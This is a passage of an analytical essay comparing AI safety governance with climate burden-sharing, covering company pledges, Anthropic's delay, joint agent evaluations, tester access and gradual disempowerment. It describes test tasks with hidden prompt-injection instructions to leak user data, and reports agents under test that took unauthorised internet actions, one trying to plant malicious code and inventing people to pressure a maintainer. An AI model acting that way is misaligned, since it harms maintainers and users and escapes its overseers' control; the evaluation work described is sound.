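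Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. Under the Paris Agreement, each new target should go beyond the last one. Under the Seoul text, companies agreed only to be open about changes, which may strengthen or weaken their commitments.

More encouragingly, a company could score 54 per cent, three times the median, just by adopting the best practice that any competitor already follows on each criterion.

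### From promise to law

Even if companies have broken some promises, defenders of voluntary pledges can argue, as Wildeford does, that pledges are a normal first stage of regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before governments wrote many of them into law. Nobody yet knows exactly which safety measures work for advanced AI, and a bad law is hard to repeal. Letting companies try different measures gives lawmakers tested options to copy.

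Pledges can also have legal effects before any such law exists. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, a developer that skips the tests and causes a disaster will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. A company that publicly breaks a pledge also risks its reputation and gives politicians a reason to intervene.

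Events since Seoul partly support this argument. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, including for models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to regulators. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

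Singer reports that a Chinese industry alliance guided by a government ministry drew up a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that the pledge became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The same alliance led the work on the commitments that DeepSeek signed.

The process has also been fast by the standards of climate diplomacy. SB 53 took effect two and a half years after the first White House commitments. Climate negotiators needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and its targets are still not binding.

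But these laws share the pledges' weaknesses. If a framework says that a company "may consider" a pause, it is hard to see how the company could violate it, and Stelling and colleagues note that even what counts as a violation under the law is unclear. Fining companies for breaking their own rules may also encourage them to write looser ones. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. A developer in a close race might well accept that fine to gain a few weeks' lead.

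Wildeford himself thinks voluntary pledges will not be enough for long. A company can drop one whenever it likes, as Google did in 2025 with its promise not to build AI for weapons. Aviation also had decades to turn its practices into law and could learn from each crash, whereas a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave nobody to learn from it.

### When 90 per cent is not enough

AI companies have kept about half of their White House commitments, and new climate pledges would deliver about half of the cuts needed by 2035 to keep warming below 2 °C. Although these shortfalls are similar in size, they can do very different amounts of harm.

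Suppose Arden, the rich country in the earlier example, promises to cut 20 million tonnes and manages 18 million. It has missed its target, but it has still delivered 90 per cent of the promised cut. Some countries' cuts also help when global emissions rise. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Without the cuts, the world would be emitting another 1.8 billion tonnes a year.

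A developer might follow its safety framework for nine models and ignore it for the tenth. If thieves then steal the tenth model's weights and use them to make a pathogen, the developer's compliance on the other nine will not reduce the harm.

The problem grows with the number of developers, as it did with the number of players in the weakest-link games. If five countries each deliver 90 per cent of their promised cuts, together they deliver 90 per cent of the total. But if five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping a vital promise, the chance that all five keep it is 59 per cent.

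A breach may also make other developers less cautious. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have already released. Once one developer releases something dangerous, a rival can release a similar model and reasonably argue that it has added little to the danger, without breaking its own pledge.

An average score is therefore a poor measure of safety for promises like these, because it treats companies' efforts as if they added up. The 17 per cent average for protecting model weights includes companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, which largely do not build their own models. Safety depends more on the weakest protection at any developer with a truly dangerous model.

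This asymmetry does not apply to every promise. If a company is late with a report or fails to label some images, the harm is usually limited and the company can do better next time. Doing 90 per cent of the work on commitments like these probably brings about 90 per cent of the benefit. The asymmetry matters for promises meant to prevent a dangerous model from causing irreversible harm, such as the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model above its threshold. People who doubt that such models are coming have less reason to worry about a single breach.

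### What Anthropic's delay achieved

A developer can also do more than it promised, and a recent case gives some idea of how much that helps. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons he gave were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, which means getting the model to do what its developers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

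In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). On that estimate, each week that Anthropic waited gained the world less than half a day. The main reason is that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when the training run starts.

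Anthropic also announced an experiment that may matter more. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei has proposed that the law require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives estimates for both waits, assuming they apply to one model after another while AI speeds up AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
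|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. That model relies on an assumption about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has observed, so the exact numbers of days deserve little trust. The more reliable point is that a company gains little time by delaying one training run while its research continues.

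Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

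But delay is only one measure of restraint, and it was not the main purpose of the six weeks. If Anthropic used them to make its weights harder to steal, it reduced the risk from its own model, and also the total risk unless its rivals speed up in response. Lifland also sees some value in practising waiting periods before anyone needs longer ones. Better security could easily do more good than two or three extra days, although outsiders can't yet tell how much safer the model will be.

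A single developer can therefore do a good deal to reduce the danger it creates, but it can't give the world much more time. Even a six-week delay would use up a large part of a lead that may be only a few months long. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

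## How far evaluation science and standards add up across countries

Countries could hardly agree to slow down together without some way of finding out which models are dangerous. That takes tests, and some agreement on how to run them. Governments already share part of this work, and it is probably the part of AI safety that most resembles cutting carbon. Three questions help to show how close the resemblance is:

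1. Does one more contribution, from any country, raise the total?
2. Can one contributor replace another?
3. Does the work keep its value if others stop?

Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions add up across countries. If Corva closes a coal plant, global emissions fall by as much as they would if Arden made the same cut, and Corva's cut still counts if Brell gives up on its own.

### A joint test of AI agents

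In November 2023 Britain set up a government institute to test advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Other governments followed, and in 2024 they joined Britain in forming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

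The network has published three joint tests. The latest, from July 2025, covered AI agents, which answer questions and also use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore led the first half, which covered fraud and leaks of private information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger, or posting a batch of tweets, one of which included a password. All the tools were simulated.

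Two models acted as agents and two others graded them. People then graded the same work, so the institutes could also check how reliable the automated graders were.

| Model | Role | Result, depending on the language |
|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | Agent | Passed 33 to 57% of tasks, 46% on average |
| B (smaller, open-weight) | Agent | Passed 14 to 35% of tasks, 23% on average |
| C (large, closed) | Grader | Disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks |
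| D (smaller, open-weight) | Grader | Disagreed with people on 23 to 41% of tasks |

The pass rates look alarming partly because they count incompetence as well as danger. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools, and in English, agents made execution errors on about 30 per cent of harmless tasks. Each model attempted the tasks only once in each language, so small differences between languages mean little. The results for the automated graders are more useful. These graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient, so a government that relied on them alone would tend to think agents safer than they are.

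Britain led the other half, which covered hacking. British, Australian and EU testers gave two open-source models 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. All three teams first ran the same baseline, then each varied settings such as the randomness of the model's output, the amount of text it could process or the tools it could use. Most settings made little difference, though more randomness lowered one model's performance. The choice of exercises mattered far more, since both models did much worse on the harder set.

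### What each institute added

The countries' work on the agent test comes close to adding up, because each contributed something the group would otherwise have lacked. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. France tried another model and a different set of instructions for the graders. Korea varied the randomness and size of the models, and found that larger models generally behaved more safely.

The institutes could combine their results because they had agreed on a common setup, a step that adding up tonnes of carbon doesn't require. If Australia had used different exercises or a different scoring rule, nobody could have told whether a change in the results came from the setting it was studying.

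The institutes could replace each other more easily in some jobs than in others. Any competent team can change a model's randomness setting. Languages are harder to cover, though the network tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the shared graders did worst in the languages of people with the least control over the graders, but it does not claim that this lack of control caused the errors.

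Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in all three joint tests. The institutes that led a test always ran the models themselves. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any test, although both translated tasks, graded answers and wrote up results. Canada is rich, so money can't be the whole explanation. Either institute may have chosen its role, and the published records may be incomplete. But nothing in those records suggests that Kenya could have taken over if Singapore had dropped out.

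The United States is a good case for the third question. It took no part in the agent test, but its earlier work was still useful, because the hacking teams used a version of the harder exercises that the American institute had published.

That value fades, however, so countries have to keep repeating shared evaluations. A tonne of carbon avoided in 2025 still helps the climate in 2026, whereas a test of a 2025 model reveals little about its successor. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025, so the network's most recent shared results describe models now well behind the frontier.

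### Where the addition stops

Suppose there are 100 plausible ways to misuse a new model, and three countries can each test 40. By dividing the list, they could cover all 100. If each country instead picks its 40 independently and at random, they will cover only about 78 on average. A fourth country that did the same would add fewer than nine on average.

Some repetition in testing is worthwhile. In the agent test, Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English tasks. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends overlapping efforts in AI governance more generally, because they protect against the failure of any single effort and let governments see which approach works best. Both are good reasons not to leave all testing to one laboratory. But the benefit shrinks as tests are repeated. In the hacking exercises, uncertainty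 about the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the next five added little. Although those were repeated attempts by the same model, repeated checks by different institutes probably follow a similar pattern.

Overlap between countries' tests is also less reassuring when they all use the same software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes run their tests on Inspect, a free tool that the British institute built. Sharing a tool makes their results easier to combine, but a flaw in Inspect could mislead all of them at once.

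The tests most relevant to a catastrophe are among the hardest to share. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they can, but it would hold back test data on hacking or on chemical and biological weapons, because criminals could use it. Publishing a test can also make it useless, since a developer may end up training a model on the answers.

Skilled testers are scarce too, and each can work full-time for only one institute. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and Wählisch (2026) reports in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that four cities are competing to host it. If it hires its testers from the British institute, the number of testers worldwide won't rise. If it trains new people or attracts engineers from jobs unrelated to safety, the number will rise. A government's evaluation budget is therefore a poor measure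 of how much it adds to the world's testing capacity.

Adding another tester can make things worse. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it, though it found and disclosed the problem itself. Containing dangerous models during tests is a weakest-link good, so each new institute needs adequate controls before it starts testing.

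### Who lets the testers in

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but a government needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model before its release. The British institute has no legal power to require that cooperation.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration then changed its mind (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and the British institute regained access after 17 days.

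A simple formula captures the problem. If eᵢ is the effort that country i puts into testing an unreleased model, and a is the testers' access to it, from 0 for none to 1 for full access, the value of their work is roughly

V = a(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The countries' contributions inside the brackets can substitute for one another. But if a developer sets *a* to 0, *V* is 0 however many testers the countries hire. During those 17 days, Canada and Japan could not have made up for Britain's loss of access by doubling their own staff. American agencies could still examine the models, but other governments would have had to trust the results without checking them.

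A developer can still influence what happens after it grants access. Wählisch points out that an institute may lose future access if it criticises a company too strongly, and that it can't make the company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. Companies can also mention government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That is slightly too strong, given the work of the government institutes, but those institutes also depend on the companies' consent.

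The joint tests largely avoided this problem. The hacking teams used open-source models, and the institutes cared more about improving their methods than about judging particular products. The tests are therefore good evidence that countries can develop methods together, but much weaker evidence that they can jointly check the next frontier model before its release.

### Pooling what scientists know

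Published research is easier to pool because nobody needs a developer's permission to read it. Two international bodies now review it for governments, much as the IPCC reviews climate science. One is the group of experts Britain convened to produce the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The other is a 40-member panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, a year after it adopted a Global Digital Compact calling for a scientific panel on AI.

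These reviews do well on all three questions. A sound experiment from Nairobi can correct a mistake as well as one from Toronto. If one reviewer leaves, another with similar expertise can take over. Everyone can still read a finished report if a government withdraws its support. The Manhattan Declaration, a 2024 statement that Blomquist and colleagues discuss, treats scientific understanding of AI as a shared resource that becomes more valuable as more people contribute.

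But reviewers can only pool what someone has already found out. Kerry and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report: "Developers still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate". Adding reviewers will not fill that gap, and developers who do understand their models may not share what they know. The reports also go out of date faster than the IPCC's because AI models change so quickly.

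A second panel that reads the same papers probably adds little to the science. It may still be worth having if some governments would trust a UN panel more than a report that Britain started, though developers are free to ignore both.

### Writing a standard

An evaluation standard is an agreed set of rules that lets people compare and trust each other's tests. One current example is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum last updated in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power and time to test properly, and they must be free to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

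Barrett classes standards as a coordination problem, while Blomquist and colleagues class the joint development of assessment standards as aggregate effort. Both are right, because Blomquist and colleagues are mainly concerned with producing a standard and Barrett with whether people use it.

Written work on evaluation does add up across countries. In July 2026 the international network completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, which builds on an earlier American document, NIST AI 800-2. Members also published papers on related problems, including one from Singapore on how to test a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it, and one from France on what to prioritise when time and money are short. An expert from Japan could presumably have written either paper, and both remain useful if the people who wrote them move on to other work.

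However, some contributions to a standard are worth more than others, so drafting is closer to a weighted sum than a plain one. Adan and colleagues warn that the drafters of standards such as AEF-1 have mostly been organisations that already had the means to meet them. They examined eight evaluations with African evaluators and found that none documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Adding a first drafter who has had to run tests on expiring cloud credits would probably improve the standard more than adding another from a well-funded laboratory.

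Drafters also have national interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, says the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. That need not make the text worse, but it does mean the contributors are bargaining as well as adding to a shared body of work.

### Getting others to use it

Suppose each of ten institutes must spend 3 units to convert its tests to a common format, and gains 1 unit for every other institute whose results it can then compare with its own. If two others have converted, an institute that follows them loses 1 unit overall. If five have, it gains 2. The situation is stable when nobody has converted and when everybody has. Once all ten have converted, none gains by going back, so they need no penalties to keep the agreement.

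This is Barrett's coordination problem, and the three questions have different answers here. The first institute to switch gets no benefit, and one that has switched loses most of the benefit if the others switch back. Blomquist and colleagues also note that standards improve with wider adoption.

Institutes may also want a common standard but disagree about whose it should be. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like Inspect to become the industry standard, partly because that would give British firms an advantage. American or French officials might reasonably prefer something else, although they would probably all rather use Inspect than have ten incompatible tools.

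Adopting shared standards is more of a coordination problem for evaluators than for developers. A developer gives up little by adopting a common file format, but to meet AEF-1 it has to give outsiders access and let them present their findings as they see fit. A company that refuses may avoid embarrassment and launch sooner than its rivals. If customers or insurers came to expect an AEF-1 evaluation, refusing would put a developer at a disadvantage, and the problem would look more like coordination again. Until then, developers have some of the same temptation to hold out as a country that would rather not cut its emissions.

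### Enforcing it against developers who can move

A government could remove the temptation by requiring such evaluations. But it might then face what Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight", the move to countries with weaker rules.

Suppose Arden requires an independent evaluation that delays each launch by two months, which costs its developer $1 billion in lost sales. Moving to Brell, which has no such law, would cost $600 million, so the developer moves. If Brell passes the same law but Corva does not, the developer can move to Corva for a similar cost, and Brell's law achieves nothing. Enforcement is therefore a weakest-link good, limited by the laxest rule in any country where the developer could work, and neither coordination nor aggregate effort describes it well. Another strict country may add nothing, cannot make up for a lax one, and may lose its effect if another country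 relaxes its rules.

Flight would probably be harder than this. A frontier developer needs huge data centres, reliable power and hundreds of specialists, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A country without data centres will not attract a frontier developer just by having no rules. For now, the potential weak links are the countries that could host one, and there are far fewer of those than there are UN members.

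A jurisdiction with a large market can also regulate what companies sell there, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act does this, so a developer that left Europe would still have to comply or give up its European customers. This method is much less effective for models that a company uses only internally, and some of the gravest dangers could arise before a model is on sale. The government of the country where the developer works has by far the most power over those models.

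Blomquist and colleagues do not estimate how often developers would leave, but the threat of leaving can weaken enforcement even if nobody moves. A government that expects strict rules to drive away a prized industry may write looser ones, and its neighbours may then feel pressure to do the same.

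## Gradual harm and societal resilience

Evaluations and developers' safety rules matter most if the gravest danger comes from a particular model. But AI might do its worst damage slowly, through ordinary use in every country. Such harm would be much more like climate change, which would weaken the case against dividing responsibility for AI safety among governments the way they divide emissions cuts.

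### Two routes to catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. Both could end in an existential catastrophe, which wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and usually caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a harmful goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

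Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrustful populations resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

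This story still contains a single event, the cyberattack. But preventing it might only postpone the collapse, because a society that fragile could fall to the next shock.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's collapse scenario is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the complexity is real and says researchers should monitor and simulate it. Her scenario explains how a collapse could happen, but gives little idea of how likely it is.

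### How people could lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no triggering shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do this partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
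3. If AI takes over that work, institutions will need people less, and people will have less power over them.
4. AI will also make institutions better at pursuing whatever already pays, including things that harm people.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
6. If enough of this happens together, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect decisions, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

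The argument depends mostly on its third step. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies serve ordinary people largely because those people earn and spend money. Governments have a similar reason to look after the citizens who pay their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

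This loss of human influence can happen without anyone seizing power or any AI disobeying its instructions. A company that insists on people checking every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. The process could even be pleasant for a while, because people might get richer as their influence shrinks.

Obvious remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

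Pensioners are an awkward case for this argument because they do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies compete hard for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners won their rights in societies that needed workers, and that nobody knows how long such rights would last in a society that didn't. That seems fair, but it makes the third step a guess about institutions that have never existed.

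### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also notice what is happening to them and organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

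Jedlička's criticism is good, but he concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest, which would weaken the protests he relies on. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, because he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

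Slow adoption might give people more time to respond. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the use of AI in areas where mistakes are dangerous lags decades behind its invention, partly because tools often do worse in practice than in tests. For example, one widely discussed system for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than operators can protect against the risks. Caution therefore seems less likely to slow dangerous uses than it once was.

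### Do gradual harms add up across countries?

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage. The comparison works well for harm that builds up over time, but less well for burden-sharing, which also requires contributions from different places to be interchangeable.

Suppose companies in Arden, the rich country in the earlier examples, replace a million clerks with AI. Corva, the poor country, can protect every clerk's job at home without helping any clerks in Arden. Every country is affected by the total carbon dioxide in the air, but no country is affected in the same way by the total number of unemployed clerks in the world.

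Some harms do cross borders, however. Let aᵢ be the harm that arises in country i, and s the fraction of it that each other country also suffers. The harm that country i suffers is then

Hᵢ = aᵢ + s × (the harm arising in all other countries)

If 10 units of harm arise in Arden, 6 in Brell and 2 in Corva, the countries suffer the following amounts.

| Fraction that spills over | Arden | Brell | Corva |
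|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| A fifth (s = 0.2) | 11.6 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| All (s = 1) | 18 | 18 | 18 |

If Brell prevents 5 of its 6 units, Corva gains nothing in the first row, 1 unit in the second and 5 in the third. Carbon belongs in the third row, the only one where one country's effort can fully replace another's.

Most job losses belong near the first row, and cyberattacks and financial crashes somewhere in the middle. Cultural harms may most resemble carbon emissions, because AI developers everywhere train on much of the same internet. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot took on a volatile, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm so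 far is small, but a country could not have kept Sydney out of the shared data by making its own chatbots polite.

Even within one country, gradual harms may not simply add together. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, distrust makes the blackout worse and the blackout deepens the distrust, so the benefit of preventing one depends on the other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear, with many agents contributing to it.

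Countries also compete, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Jedlička thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy will lead to different outcomes. These differences are reassuring only if the more cautious countries can withstand the competition. If they can't, they need mutual restraint in how countries use AI, which a fair division of effort would not provide.

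### Adapting to AI

Gradual harm does give every country work to do at home. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places much of the work of managing such harm after deployment, including making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs. This work contributes to societal resilience, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm once dangerous AI capabilities exist.

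*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of reducing risk. One is to change which capabilities developers build and who gets them. The other, adaptation, takes those capabilities as given and changes the rest of society. The paper compares the first to cutting emissions and the second to building flood defences.

They divide adaptation by when it takes effect. If a criminal wants to use AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff, the company can avoid the attack by keeping staff addresses private, defend against it by training people to spot fakes, or remedy some of the damage by having planted false documents among the real ones. They give other examples, including these:

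| Danger | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime | Detect AI-generated content | Rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Attack on a power grid | Prosecute attackers across borders | Use AI to find and repair flaws | Keep backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of important decisions | Require human oversight | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles |

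Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will become more important as AI gets cheaper and more organisations can build it. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Governments can supervise a few developers much more easily than hundreds.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, with alignment as only one of them. They consider resilience the most neglected kind and write that it "must become central". They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will determine how fast AI transforms society.

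But I expect that slowness to affect defences too, since an organisation that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to adopt protections against it. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Kapoor and colleagues are also announcing a new research organisation, so they offer more of a plan for studying resilience than evidence that it works.

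### Repairing software

Resilience depends on the efforts of many people, as software repair shows. Varian uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways those efforts can combine. The city's safety may depend on the builders' total work (sum), the lowest point of the wall (weakest link) or, if there are several walls, the highest one (best shot).

Keeping software secure involves all three rules. People in different countries can search different parts of a program for flaws, so their discoveries add up until they start finding the same flaws. One good repair is then enough for every user, but each organisation has to install it, and one unpatched computer may let an attacker into the whole network.

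The slowest stage limits the benefit of the others, as a made-up example shows.

| Flaws found | Flaws repaired | Share of repairs a typical user installs | Flaws closed for that user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 80% | 480 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 300 |

Programmers can't keep up with the software flaws they already know about, so finding twice as many achieves nothing. A country that wants to help should fund repairs before it funds more searching.

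AI also makes it more dangerous to install security patches slowly. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and an open-weight model has already done this cheaply with Firefox.

Varian's model of attackers helps show what cheaper attacks could do. It divides each side's cost per unit of effort by what that side stands to gain, and the side with the lower ratio has the advantage. Suppose a unit of effort costs a hospital 1 and a working system is worth 20 to it, a ratio of 0.05. A unit also costs a criminal 1, but a successful attack is worth 10 to him, a ratio of 0.1. The criminal gives up, and the hospital does just enough to keep him out. If AI cuts the criminal's cost to 0.4, his ratio falls to 0.04. The hospital must then defend itself as hard as it can, and he still keeps attacking. If AI also halves the hospital's cost, its ratio falls to 0.025 and the criminal gives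 up again.

Bernardi and colleagues hope to keep defenders ahead by giving them the best models before similar ones become widely available. A lead of a few months will help only if defenders can find flaws, repair them and install the fixes in that time.

An organisation can also make up for some of its weak points. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* argues that engineers build secure systems with redundant safeguards, as they do planes and bridges. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, an attacker gets past all three one time in a thousand.

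### Who gains from a repair

The incentive to free ride also differs between stages. Everyone can use a repair to shared software, so each user would like somebody else to write it. Varian finds that when the outcome depends on users' combined effort and the users are alike, adding more users does not increase the total effort they volunteer, even though more effort becomes worthwhile. A free program could therefore gain many users without getting any more maintenance.

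Installing a repair is different because most of the benefit goes to whoever installs it. A hospital that updates its computers protects its own patients first. Even so, people neglect precautions that would benefit them. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* reports that most people say they care about security but don't protect their systems, although the technology is readily available.

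Varian also suggests that when efforts add up, a court should fine whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply. For a software flaw, that will often be the company that wrote the program. When the weakest effort decides the outcome, the court should instead set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls below it. A government could apply such a standard to hospitals and power companies without waiting for an international agreement.

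### One blind spot in disease surveillance

Disease surveillance gives countries more reason to worry about each other's defences. Suppose the number of cases of a new disease doubles every five days. A country with good laboratories notices the outbreak after ten days, when one case has become four, while a country without them notices after 40 days, when there are 256. Arden could double the number of its own laboratories and still learn no sooner about an outbreak in Corva.

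Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which require governments to pass on warnings within a set time. But a government can't report an outbreak it hasn't detected. This matters for AI because someone who used a model to design a pathogen could choose to release it where surveillance is poor.

Arden can compensate a little by testing travellers, so surveillance is not a strict weakest-link good. Still, adding a laboratory in the country with none will usually help the world more than adding one in a country with fifty. An unrepaired computer in Corva mainly endangers Corva, unless attackers use it against other countries.

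### Free riding when most of the benefit stays at home

Mengesha expects underinvestment in resilience because its benefits are spread widely while its costs fall on a few. This argument is persuasive for an AI company that has to slow down or keep emergency staff ready mostly for other people's benefit, but less so for a government protecting its own water supply.

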